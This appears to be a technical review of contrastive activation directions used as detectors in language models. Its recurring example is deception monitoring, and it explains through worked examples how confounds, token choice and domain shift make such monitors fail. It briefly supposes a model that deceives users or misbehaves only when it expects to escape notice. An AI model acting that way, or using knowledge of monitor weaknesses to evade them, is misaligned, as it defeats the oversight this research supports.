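# Contrastive concept directions in language models: does validation accuracy predict detection on new data?

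## Reading a concept from a model's activations

A concept direction is a vector in the space of a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes text. Researchers find one by running the model on pairs of contrasting prompts, such as instructions to be honest and instructions to deceive, and comparing the activations. They then use the direction as a detector. The further a new text's activations lie along it, the more strongly the concept is supposed to be present. These detectors take very little compute to run, and they often score almost perfectly on held-out examples from the data used to find the direction. They often do much worse on other kinds of data, which raises the question of what the near-perfect scores show.

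### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, 32 of them in a small model such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each layer holds an attention block, which carries information from one token position to another, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position by itself. Neither block overwrites the vector it receives. It computes something from the vector and adds the result back on. With $x^l$ for a token's vector as it enters layer $l$, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, write the two additions as

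$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^l + h^l_{\text{attn}}(x^l), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + h^l_{\text{ffn}}(x^{l,\text{mid}}),$$

leaving out a normalisation step for simplicity.

The residual stream is the running total of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). According to the paper, the stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, and whatever a layer writes into it stays there unless another layer deletes it. A concept that becomes readable at one layer should therefore stay readable for many layers afterwards.

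Here, an activation is the residual stream at one token and one layer. A 50-token text produces 1,600 activations in a 32-layer model, so a detector needs a rule for which to use. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) try three rules for the tokens: take the last one, average over all of them, or take an average with weights learned in training. They also restrict which tokens they use. In their deception data, the system prompt (the standing instruction at the top of a conversation) contains the word "deceptive", so they score only the assistant's reply.

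### Projection onto a direction

To score an activation, one projects it onto the direction, which comes down to a dot product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up. Suppose a model's residual stream had three dimensions, and that the direction for deception were $d = (\tfrac{2}{3}, -\tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3})$, a vector of length 1. Two activations, $a = (3, 0, 3)$ and $b = (1, 2, 0)$, then score

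$$d \cdot a = 2 - 0 + 2 = 4, \qquad d \cdot b = \tfrac{2}{3} - \tfrac{2}{3} + 0 = 0.$$

The activation $b$ is far from zero, but it is perpendicular to the direction, so it adds nothing to the score and this detector misses whatever $b$ represents. Adding $b$ to $a$ gives $(4, 2, 3)$, which still scores 4.

A problem arises when a change unrelated to deception has a component along $d$. Suppose formal wording, in this toy model, shifts every activation by $(1, 0, \tfrac{1}{2})$. The projection of that shift is $\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3} = 1$, so a formal text's deception score rises by one point even though the text is no more deceptive. The dot product adds up everything that lies along $d$, so the score alone doesn't show whether deception or formality raised it.

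### Representation engineering

Finding and using such directions is called representation engineering, a name that Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced in *Representation Engineering* (October 2023). They contrast it with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network from the bottom up through its neurons and circuits. Their top-down approach studies patterns of activity across many neurons, a view borrowed from one school of cognitive neuroscience, without analyzing the individual neurons and circuits that produce them. They built on the long-standing practice of training probes (small classifiers, usually linear) on networks' hidden layers, and on earlier work that steered language models with the difference between two activations.

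Zou and colleagues divide the field into reading and control. Reading locates a direction for a concept and scores new text by the dot product of its activations with that direction. In one demonstration, they scan a chat model token by token and layer by layer while it lies or tells the truth. Control, which most people now call steering, changes the model's output by modifying its activations, for example by adding the direction to them. A later survey by Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), instead defines the whole field by control and treats identifying a concept as a first step towards it.

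Validation accuracy measures only how well a direction reads a concept. Directions can also steer a model, but the best directions for steering are not always the best for detection. When Bajwa and Poesio tested the same directions both ways, the type that best detected deception and high-stakes situations on new data was not the type that steered best by their main measure. For two of their three behaviours, the best layers for steering also came well before the best layer for detection. Zou and colleagues argue that a reading method deserves more trust if it also permits effective control, because control gives causal evidence, while reading alone shows only a correlation between activity and concept. A detector still needs evidence of detection, and for that Zou and colleagues themselves ask for prediction accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar data.

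### Accuracy and AUROC

For example, three deceptive texts might have projection scores of 4, 3 and 1, while three honest texts have scores of 2, 0 and −1.

Accuracy is the share of texts that fall on the correct side of a threshold, so it can't be calculated until someone chooses a threshold. With a threshold of 2.5, the detector misclassifies the deceptive text that scored 1 and classifies the other five correctly, for an accuracy of 5/6, or 83%. With a threshold of 1.5, the same detector also misclassifies the honest text that scored 2, and its accuracy on the same texts falls to 4/6, or 67%.

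AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so it depends only on how the detector ranks the examples. Suppose a deception detector gives three deceptive texts scores of 4, 3 and 1, and three honest texts scores of 2, 0 and −1. The deceptive text scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 1 against 2, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. A value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score honest texts above deceptive ones.

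The two measures part company when data change. Suppose that a new batch of texts has some feature in common, such as a longer format, which pushes every activation 4 units along the direction:

| | Deceptive | Honest | Accuracy at 2.5 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts | 4, 3, 1 | 2, 0, −1 | 5/6 | 8/9 |
| Every score raised by 4 | 8, 7, 5 | 6, 4, 3 | 3/6 | 8/9 |

All six texts now sit above the threshold and accuracy drops to a coin toss, yet the detector orders them exactly as well as before. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) makes the general point that AUROC depends on ranks alone, so no transformation that preserves the order can alter it. Bajwa and Poesio prefer it for this reason: no threshold is comparable between familiar and unfamiliar data, or even between two ways of computing a direction on the same data. A loss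 of accuracy on new data may mean nothing worse than a misplaced threshold. A loss of AUROC means that the ordering itself has got worse, and moving the threshold won't repair it. (A monitor in use still needs a threshold, of course, and somebody has to set it.)

### Source and target domains

Researchers fit a direction on data from the source domain, and the direction then has to work on different data, the target domain. In Bajwa and Poesio's deception experiment, the source domain is 306 true facts, each cut off before its last five words and placed under two system prompts, one for an honest assistant and one for a deceptive assistant. One target domain is 371 roleplay scenarios in which a character has an incentive to lie, each with an honest and a deceptive answer.

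In-distribution validation means scoring the direction on held-out examples from the source domain. Bajwa and Poesio hold out 20% of the facts. These facts aren't used to fit the direction, but they share their format, length, system prompts and subject matter with the facts that are. This validation guards against a direction that has merely memorised its examples, but it doesn't show whether roleplayed lies resemble instructed ones. In this case, the best AUROC fell from 1.000 on the held-out facts to 0.706 on the roleplay.

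Researchers also use held-out source data to choose among candidate detectors. Five probe designs at each of 32 layers would give 160 candidates, and nobody knows in advance which is best. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) uses the usual procedure in its simplest form. It fits a direction at every layer on one part of the data, scores programs by projection, keeps the layer that most often ranks the correct program above the incorrect one on a second part, and tests that layer on a third. *Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection* (2026) does the same across domains. With one question-answering dataset as the target, it picks the layer with the best average validation AUROC on the five others, without using target labels.

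In this report, "out-of-distribution detection" means detecting a concept, such as deception, in a target domain. In much of machine learning, the term means flagging inputs that don't resemble the data a model knows. *Not All Layers Are Equal* (2026), on the image-and-text model CLIP, is about the second task. It also deals with choosing layers, so it is easy to confuse with work on the first task in a search, but results on flagging strange images don't bear directly on whether a deception direction still works on new conversations.

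### Rare events and missing labels

Reading concepts from activations is useful mainly for monitoring. A company that deploys a language model would like to know when the model deceives a user. Bajwa and Poesio note that the model's output is not enough to detect this, since even its written reasoning does not always match its internal reasoning. A linear probe uses activations the model already computes, so it takes little extra compute and can run on every conversation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) proposes a cascade in which probes screen every conversation and pass uncertain cases to a language-model classifier that needs more compute.

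Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, observes that labelled conversations are scarce for the concepts one most wants to monitor, so developers almost always ask another language model to write the training data. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, plan for a future with thousands of examples of good behaviour and between one and ten of misbehaviour, either because training has mostly worked or because the model misbehaves only when it expects to get away with it. They use no validation set, reasoning that all the positive examples would be needed for training. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers currently lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

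When deception is rare, most of a monitor's flags can also be wrong even if its AUROC is high. Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 is deceptive, and a monitor flags 90% of the deceptive conversations and 5% of the honest ones. Out of 100,000 conversations, it flags 90 of the 100 deceptive ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 honest ones, so fewer than 2 flags in 100 are correct. Its AUROC could easily be 0.95. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for image analysis, gives a similar simulated case in which the AUROC is 0.95 but the average precision, which takes into account the share of flags that are correct, is only 0.32.

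*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) argues that AUROC is not misleading for rare events, because it has the same probabilistic meaning whatever the share of positives. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* agrees, though some researchers conclude otherwise. The two papers seem to be right when the aim is to compare a direction across domains. If deception is common in the source data and rare in the target data, that difference alone does not change the expected AUROC, so a drop must have another cause. Precision is also useful for deciding how to staff a review team.

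### The argument from validation to deployment

A developer without labelled target data can rely only on the score on held-out source data. Basing a decision on that score requires four premises.

1. The two members of each contrastive pair differ in the concept and in nothing else that the direction could pick up.
2. A high score on held-out source data therefore shows that the direction tracks the concept.
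3. A direction that tracks the concept in the source domain also tracks it in new domains.
4. The candidate with the best score in the source domain is also the best one in the new domains.

Conclusion: select the candidate with the best validation score, and deploy it.

Parts of this argument are common in print. Bajwa and Poesio write that subtracting the activations of paired examples cancels what the pair shares and so isolates the behaviour. Zou and colleagues take the success of truth directions from several data sources as a strong sign that such directions generalise. Researchers commonly choose a layer by its validation score. But attributing the whole argument to any of these researchers would be unfair. Bajwa and Poesio say that in-distribution performance cannot distinguish a probe that has learned the behaviour from one that has learned features correlated with it, and they base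 their conclusions on other data.

The premises can fail separately. If the pairs differ in tone as well as honesty, a perfect validation score could reflect either difference, so the second premise fails along with the first. Even if the pairs are flawless, the third premise could be false, because the model may not represent an instructed falsehood about Pluto in the same way as a salesman's lie in a roleplay.

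The fourth premise is about ranking, and it can hold or fail independently of the third. If every candidate lost exactly 0.2 of AUROC on the new data, the one with the highest validation score would still be the best, though it might no longer be good enough to deploy. If instead half the candidates lost nothing and the other half lost 0.4, and nothing in the source data showed which were which, a good detector would exist but the validation score would be useless for finding it. Developers already face a mild version of this problem when several layers tie for the top score. Bajwa and Poesio take the earliest of the tied layers and *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* takes the deepest, and the score gives no reason to prefer either rule.

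## How contrasting prompts yield a direction

Researchers use much the same procedure to produce all the candidate directions that they rank by validation score. They write pairs of contrasting prompts, run the model on them, pick which tokens to read, and reduce the activations at each layer to one vector. They then decide which end of the vector means more of the concept, and score new text by projecting its activations onto the vector. Every step involves choices, and two reasonable choices can produce perpendicular directions from the same pairs.

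### Writing the pairs

A contrastive pair can keep the same text and change only an instruction, as Bajwa and Poesio do with their unfinished facts. Zou and colleagues use this design for what they call functions, things a model does, such as lying. The model processes the same reply under both instructions, so any difference in its activations on that reply must come from the instruction.

For concepts such as truthfulness, the contrasting prompts use the same question with different texts. Each prompt contains a statement and an instruction to consider the amount of truthfulness in it, then ends with "The amount of truthfulness is". The model needs some estimate of truthfulness at that point to predict the next word.

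Pairs can also differ by a single letter. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) uses multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as refusing a request. Both prompts in a pair contain the same question, but one ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the other ends with the letter of the opposite answer.

None of this takes much data: Zou and colleagues typically need between 5 and 128 examples.

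### From many tokens to one vector

Pooling combines a text's activations at a given layer, $h_1, \dots, h_T$ for $T$ tokens, into a single vector. The formulas for last-token, mean and learned-attention pooling are:

$$h_{\text{last}} = h_T, \qquad h_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t, \qquad h_{\text{attn}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t h_t \quad\text{with}\quad a_t = \frac{e^{q\cdot h_t}}{\sum_{s=1}^{T} e^{q\cdot h_s}}.$$

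In learned-attention pooling, training on labelled examples sets the vector $q$, and the tokens whose activations align with $q$ get most of the weight.

The right pooling method depends on where in the text the concept appears. Suppose 5 tokens of a 100-token reply state a lie, and each scores 4 on a deception direction while the other 95 score 0. Mean pooling gives the reply a score of 0.2, which noise could easily hide. Last-token pooling gives 0, unless the model has carried information about the lie to the last token. If $q \cdot h_t$ is 5 for the lying tokens and 0 for the rest, learned attention puts about 89% of the weight on the lying tokens, and the reply scores about 3.5.

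When a hostile tone runs through the whole reply, averaging over its tokens is hard to improve on. Averaging reduces the noise from single tokens and requires no training. Learned attention adds one trainable parameter per dimension of the residual stream, and it can learn to favor tokens that mark the concept only in the source domain.

Last-token pooling uses the final token because a token's activation in these models can draw only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token can reflect the entire text. It still may not reflect the concept, although Zou and colleagues' template nearly forces it to. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, ran an experiment to find where a model stores whether a statement is true. They gave LLaMA-2-13B the false statement that Chicago is in Canada. They then swapped in activations from a run in which the city was Toronto, one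 token and one layer at a time, and recorded how far each swap moved the model towards calling the statement true.

Swaps had an effect at the city's name, at the statement's last word and full stop, and at the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. Marks and Tegmark read the activations at the full stop. At the last word, the activations sometimes clustered by the word itself, so statements ending in "China" were grouped together whether they were true or false.

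Neighbouring tokens can give different results. Zou and colleagues tested their 7-billion-parameter chat model on scenarios that bring more or less happiness. Directions read at the last token reached 79.2% accuracy, and directions read at the word "happiness" in the template reached 76.5%. When the prompt also contained a user's randomly chosen guess at the answer, accuracy fell to 67.8% at the last token but only to 74.6% at "happiness". On science questions with the 70-billion-parameter model, however, the last token did better than the final piece of the word "truthfulness", both with and without the user's guess.

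*Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) reports even wider gaps. It compares directions read from four tokens that end every Llama-3.1-8B prompt and format the assistant's turn. Directions from the token that opens the assistant's header successfully steered the model towards 74.5% of the fears tested, such as a fear of marriage, compared with 10.3% for directions from the token that closes the header, two tokens later. For moods, the closing token did better, at 99.0% against 72.5%. These results measure steering, and a direction that fails to steer might still detect its concept. But the prompts and the algorithm were the same throughout, so the gaps show how much a direction can depend on the token it is read from.

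### The difference of means

Write $h_i^+$ for the pooled activation of the member of pair $i$ that has the concept, $h_i^-$ for its partner, and $d_i = h_i^+ - h_i^-$ for the difference. The difference-of-means direction is the average of these differences over $n$ pairs:

$$v_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i^+ - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i^- = \mu^+ - \mu^-.$$

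Marks and Tegmark call a detector built on this direction a mass-mean probe. The average of the differences within pairs equals the difference between the two sides' averages, so shuffling the partners at random would give exactly the same direction. Pairing helps this method only because it puts the same topics, in equal numbers, on both sides.

To see what that achieves, suppose that an activation is a sum of parts:

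$$h_i^+ = s_i + c + k + e_i^+, \qquad h_i^- = s_i + e_i^-.$$

Here $s_i$ is what the two members of a pair share, such as topic and format, and $c$ is the concept. The vector $k$ is anything else that accompanies the concept in every pair, and the $e$ terms vary from text to text with no pattern. Subtraction removes $s_i$ exactly. Averaging shrinks the $e$ terms, because they point in different directions in different pairs, and leaves $c + k$.

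More pairs don't help with $k$, because it is the same in all of them. If every deceptive prompt contains the word "deceptive" and every honest prompt the word "honest", the wording belongs to $k$, and ten thousand pairs will leave as much of it in the direction as ten. So the cancellation supports a weaker premise than the one the argument needs. Pairing removes what the two members have in common, and averaging removes what differs between them at random. Neither removes a confound that differs consistently. (Real activations needn't add up this neatly, either. An instruction to deceive may change the model's processing of one fact a great deal and of another hardly at all.)

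### LAT and the largest variation

Zou and colleagues' own method is Linear Artificial Tomography, or LAT. It scales each pair's difference to length 1 and takes the first principal component, the direction along which the differences vary most. In the form without centring, this is the unit vector $u$ with the largest sum of squared projections:

$$\tilde d_i = \frac{d_i}{\lVert d_i\rVert}, \qquad v_{\text{LAT}} = \arg\max_{\lVert u\rVert = 1}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(u\cdot \tilde d_i\right)^2.$$

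The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) uses the name LAT more loosely, to include methods whose last step is a supervised probe.

LAT is attractive because it can work without labels. Squaring discards the sign of each projection, so nobody has to know which member of a pair has more of the concept. Zou and colleagues often pair their texts at random. The difference of means doesn't work with random pairs, because about half the differences point one way and half the other, so they average out to almost nothing.

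But squaring also discards the information that a consistent difference is consistent. Suppose that four pairs, in a model with a two-dimensional residual stream, have the differences

$$(1, 4), \quad (1, -4), \quad (1, 4), \quad (1, -4).$$

The first coordinate might reflect deception, and the second the length of the reply. The deceptive reply is longer in half of the pairs and shorter in the others, so two of the differences are $(1, 4)$ and two are $(1, -4)$. Their mean is $(1, 0)$, since the fours cancel. The first principal component without centring is the direction with the largest sum of squares. The sum is $1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4$ along $(1, 0)$ and $16 + 16 + 16 + 16 = 64$ along $(0, 1)$. No other direction has a larger sum than $(0, 1)$, so this is the first component. Scaling the differences to unit length would not change either direction, as all four have the same length.

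The two directions are perpendicular. Along the mean direction, $(1, 0)$, the deceptive member of every pair scores 1 higher than the other. Along the LAT direction, $(0, 1)$, it scores 4 higher in two pairs and 4 lower in the other two, so this direction detects length and identifies the deceptive reply no better than chance. Averaging preserves a consistent difference even when it is small, whereas principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction with the largest sum of squares. The two methods agree when the consistent difference is also the largest. For example, with differences of $(5, \pm 4)$, the sums of squares would be 100 and 64, and both methods would give $(1, 0)$.

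In practice, the first principal component can miss the intended concept. Zou and colleagues report that a small fraction of their runs may do much worse than average, which they attribute to random samples of texts where the first component captures a superficial feature. Im and Li plotted activations for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction. Examples with and without it separated along the mean difference, but the direction in which they differed was nearly perpendicular to the first principal component.

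However, Im and Li's comparison may be unfair to LAT. PCA usually begins by centring its inputs, which means subtracting their average. If every difference is the member with the concept minus the member without it, centring removes what the differences have in common, which includes the concept. Im and Li point out that PCA has no answer in the ideal case where every difference is the same vector, because there is no variance left. That is true only with centring, because PCA without it would return the right vector.

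For functions, Zou and colleagues reverse every second difference, so that the consistent part averages to zero and centring leaves it alone. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, offers another way out. It subtracts each pair's midpoint from both members, which turns the pair into $+d_i/2$ and $-d_i/2$, and these always average to zero. Im and Li's formula includes neither step. Steering with the mean difference made the model choose the refusing answer, in their tests, 90% of the time, against 64% with PCA, and part of that gap could be down to centring. (The four-pair example is a bad place to try the reversals. Its second coordinate happens to alternate in step with them, so reversing and then centring would give $(1, 0)$ by luck. The midpoint method still gives $(0, 1)$.)

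### Logistic regression and the covariance correction

Im and Li prove that the mean difference is the best constant vector to add to activations without the concept to minimize their average squared distance from the paired activations with the concept. But a detector has to rank texts, which depends on the spread within each group as well as the distance between the groups.

Logistic regression takes the spread into account. It fits a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ so as to predict each label $y_i$, which is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is not:

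$$p_i = \sigma(w\cdot h_i + b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w\cdot h_i + b)}}, \qquad \min_{w,\,b}\ -\sum_i \big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i)\log(1 - p_i)\,\big].$$

The direction is $w$, which is perpendicular to the boundary between the two predicted classes. In practice, one usually adds a penalty on large weights, because many directions in a residual stream with thousands of dimensions can perfectly separate a few hundred examples. The penalty determines which one is chosen.

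Marks and Tegmark describe a case in which logistic regression gives a different direction from the one along which the model represents truth. Suppose, for example, that truth moves an activation by $+2$ or $-2$ along $(1, 0)$, and that an unrelated feature adds either $(1, 1)$ or $(-1, -1)$. The true statements then lie at $(3, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, and the false ones at $(-1, 1)$ and $(-3, -1)$. The means are $(2, 0)$ and $(-2, 0)$, so the difference of means recovers the truth direction, $(1, 0)$. On separable data without a penalty, logistic regression converges to the direction that leaves the widest gap between the classes, which is $(1, -1)$. Along it, both true statements score $2$ and both false ones score $-2$. The unrelated feature doesn't affect these scores, but the direction is 45° away from the truth direction.

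One can make the same adjustment directly, by correcting the mean difference with the covariance matrix $\Sigma$. This matrix records how the activations spread around the mean of their own class:

$$v_{\text{LDA}} = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu^+ - \mu^-).$$

This is linear discriminant analysis, which R. A. Fisher published in 1936. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ shrinks components along directions in which each class varies a lot and stretches those along directions in which it varies little. In the example, each class varies only along $(1, 1)$, so $\Sigma$ has no inverse. Adding a small amount to its diagonal makes it invertible, and the resulting direction approaches $(1, -1)$ as that amount shrinks. The same adjustment is necessary for real activations whenever there are fewer examples than dimensions.

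Both $(1, 0)$ and $(1, -1)$ rank the four statements perfectly, so validation scores on similar statements would not distinguish them. If the unrelated feature varied three times as much in a new domain, the mean direction would score a false statement at 1 and a true one at −1, while the corrected direction would still separate them. But if something new moved activations along $(0, 1)$, only the corrected direction's scores would change. Marks and Tegmark therefore apply the correction only when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data.

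*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) makes a similar division between probes. It calls the mass-mean probe and the support vector machine geometric, and logistic regression statistical. The distinction is smaller on perfectly separable data, because unpenalised logistic regression then ends up at the widest gap between classes, which is also what the support vector machine looks for.

### Fixing the sign and scoring new text

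Difference of means and logistic regression use labels to determine which end of the direction is positive. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary because $v$ and $-v$ capture the same variation. Choosing the wrong sign turns an AUROC of 0.9 into 0.1. *EasySteer* projects both groups onto the direction and reverses it if the examples with the concept score lower on average. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) requires a positive correlation between projections and labels, which is equivalent. Zou and colleagues also use labels to choose the sign, so LAT can find a direction without labels but needs them to use it as a detector.

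A new text $x$ then gets the score $v \cdot h(x)$, with $h(x)$ read at the same layer and pooled in the same way as before. If a researcher read the direction after a template such as "The amount of truthfulness is", an ordinary conversation doesn't contain the matching position. A monitor then has to either append the template to every conversation, which takes extra processing, or read some other token, where the direction may not fit.

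### Contrast-Consistent Search

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) fit a truth direction with Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). Each pair consists of the same yes–no question answered once with "Yes" and once with "No". One of the two answers must be true, and CCS works without labels showing which one.

The most obvious difference between the members is the answer word. To remove it, Burns and colleagues subtract the mean of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". Subtracting the group means would wipe out a difference-of-means direction, but here the groups are "Yes" and "No", and true answers occur in both, so truth survives the subtraction. (It survives because they balance their datasets. If "Yes" were always the right answer, truth would vanish along with the wording.)

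They then train a probe that turns each adjusted activation into a probability of being true, $p^+$ for the "Yes" version and $p^-$ for the "No" version. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min\{p^+, p^-\}^2.$$

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises probabilities near 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of $0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05$. Assigning 0.5 to every statement is consistent but gives a loss of 0.25.

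Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own answers, adjusted for bias towards one option, reached 67.2%, and logistic regression with labels reached 83.7%. CCS does not determine the sign of the direction, and Burns and colleagues report whichever orientation scores higher on the test set. A larger worry is that any feature with opposite values in the two members of a pair would satisfy the formula, whether or not it represents truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) likewise argues that after the subtraction step removes the wording, the next most prominent difference need not be knowledge.

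### Recursive Feature Machines

A more recent method, from *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025), starts from a nonlinear predictor called a Recursive Feature Machine. It predicts whether a concept is present in a text by comparing the text's activation with those of labelled examples, giving more weight to nearby examples. MIT News reported in February 2026 that *Science* had published the work, now titled *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*.

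To get a direction out of the predictor $f$, they compute its gradient at each training activation, meaning the direction in which a small step would change the prediction fastest. They combine the gradients into a matrix,

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(h_i)\,\nabla f(h_i)^{\top},$$

and refit the predictor with distances that $M$ has stretched along the influential directions. After several rounds, the concept vector is the top eigenvector of $M$, the single direction to which the predictions are most sensitive. If $f$ were linear, with weights $w$, every gradient would equal $w$ and the top eigenvector would be $w$ too, up to its length and sign. The method can therefore improve on a linear probe only where the activations reflect the concept nonlinearly.

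In the 2025 version, the Recursive Feature Machine's gain over logistic regression depended on the data. With Llama-3.1-8B and the best single layer, logistic regression detected hallucinated answers in the HaluEval benchmark with 92.8% accuracy, the Recursive Feature Machine with 91.6%, and LAT with 77.3%. On FAVA, a harder benchmark, the Recursive Feature Machine led logistic regression by 63.9% to 57.8%, though both figures had an uncertainty of about 3 to 4 points.

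Beaglehole and colleagues' method needs labelled prompts, as few as 64 per concept, but they don't have to form pairs. Davarmanesh and colleagues, who adopt this method, take 400 general statements and put a prefix such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage" before half of them. No statement appears in both halves, so differences in topic between the halves cancel only on average.

### Labels and pairs

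| Method | Labels | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Yes | Optional; they balance the two groups |
| Logistic regression | Yes | Optional; they balance the two groups |
| Linear discriminant analysis | Yes | Optional; they balance the two groups |
| LAT | Only to fix the sign and choose a layer | Yes, though random pairs can work |
| Contrast-Consistent Search | Only to fix the sign | Yes, two opposite answers to each question |
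| Recursive Feature Machine | Yes | No |

Contrastive prompts don't need separate labeling, because whoever wrote them knows which ones contain the instruction. But the label only records whether the instruction is present, and the model may not have acted on it. Davarmanesh and colleagues give the example of a prefix that asks the model to play someone who is afraid of snakes. The prefix should matter a lot for the question "What is your greatest fear?" and hardly at all for "What color is the sky?", yet both prompts get a label of 1.

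They replace the label of 1 with the amount of attention that the chosen token pays to the prefix. With a better choice of token alone, they could steer Llama-3.1-8B towards 78.2% of their 512 concepts. Adding the attention-based labels raised this to above 90%. Deception data have the same weakness, because a model told to deceive may still complete a fact correctly, and the usual label counts that completion as a lie.

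## What else differs between the two prompts

The difference of means recovers a sum $c + k$, where $c$ is the concept and $k$ contains any confounds, the other features that accompany the concept in every pair. The first premise of the argument, that the pairs isolate the concept, holds only if $k$ is close to zero. Nobody can inspect $k$ directly, but researchers can test a finished direction on data where the concept or a suspected confound appears without the other. Several such tests have found a large $k$.

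### Why every method keeps a consistent confound

Suppose that a new text contains the concept in amount $a$ and the confound in amount $b$, and that $c$ and $k$ are perpendicular. Its score is

$$(c + k)\cdot(a\,c + b\,k) = a\,\lVert c\rVert^2 + b\,\lVert k\rVert^2.$$

In the source domain $a$ and $b$ are always equal, so no amount of source data can show how much of a score comes from each. The concept and the confound contribute to the gap between the two classes in proportion to their squared lengths, so a confound twice as long as the concept accounts for four fifths of the gap.

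Linear discriminant analysis can make this worse, because it divides each component by its variance within a class. A fixed word in the system prompt shifts the activations by nearly the same amount every time, while the effect of an instruction to deceive varies between replies. If $c$ and $k$ have the same length, but the concept's variance is 4 and the confound's is 1, the confound's share of the gap rises from a half to four fifths. Logistic regression can have the same problem when data are plentiful. Marks and Tegmark prove that it finds the discriminant direction, given unlimited data and the same spread in both classes.

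The remaining methods don't remove such a confound either, and LAT finds $c + k$ more easily because the confound makes the sum longer. The methods differ in how they treat features that vary from pair to pair, but a feature present in every pair fits the labels as well as the concept does, so only different data can separate the two.

### Truth detectors and the word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested whether Contrast-Consistent Search and a small neural network that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on true and false statements could read a model's beliefs from its activations. Both methods failed to generalise "in very basic ways" on LLaMA 30b (the model is named in a shorter account of the same work, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*). The network had been trained only on affirmative statements, such as "The giant anteater is a fish",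 and it failed on statements containing "not". Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that it had learned a feature that correlates with truth in its training data but not beyond it.

That feature could be the probability of the text. For statements that place a city in a country, Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.85 between a statement's truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gives it. With "not" inserted, the correlation was −0.63, because the model still gives "France" a high probability after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe that tracked probability would therefore tend to classify false negated statements as true.

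To test how well probability alone predicts truth, they trained probes on 10,000 nonfactual texts that ended in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely one. These probes were accurate on some datasets, such as Spanish translations, where truth and probability correlate at 0.95. They did worse than chance on others, especially those with a negative correlation. Probes trained on true and false statements generalised better, so they must detect something besides probability.

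Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offer a more exact account of the failure. They approximate the activation of a statement on topic $i$ as

$$h \approx \mu_i + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P,$$

where $\mu_i$ is the average activation for the topic, $\tau$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector $t_G$ is a general truth direction, which points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The vector $t_P$ flips with negation: it points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

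Suppose that the two are perpendicular with lengths 1 and 2, so that $t_G = (1, 0)$ and $t_P = (0, 2)$, and subtract the topic's average. True affirmative statements then lie at $(1, 2)$ and false ones at $(-1, -2)$. Their difference of means is $(2, 4)$, which points the same way as $d = (1, 2)$. Logistic regression gives the same direction, because the widest gap between two points runs along the line that joins them. A detector that uses $d$ produces these scores:

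| Statement | Truth | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | True | (1, 2) | 5 |
| Paris is in Japan | False | (−1, −2) | −5 |
| Paris is not in Japan | True | (1, −2) | −3 |
| Paris is not in France | False | (−1, 2) | 3 |

The AUROC is 1.0 on held-out affirmative statements but 0.0 on negated ones, where every false statement scores above every true one. If the training set had contained equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, the second coordinate would have cancelled, leaving the direction $(1, 0)$, which ranks every true statement above every false one.

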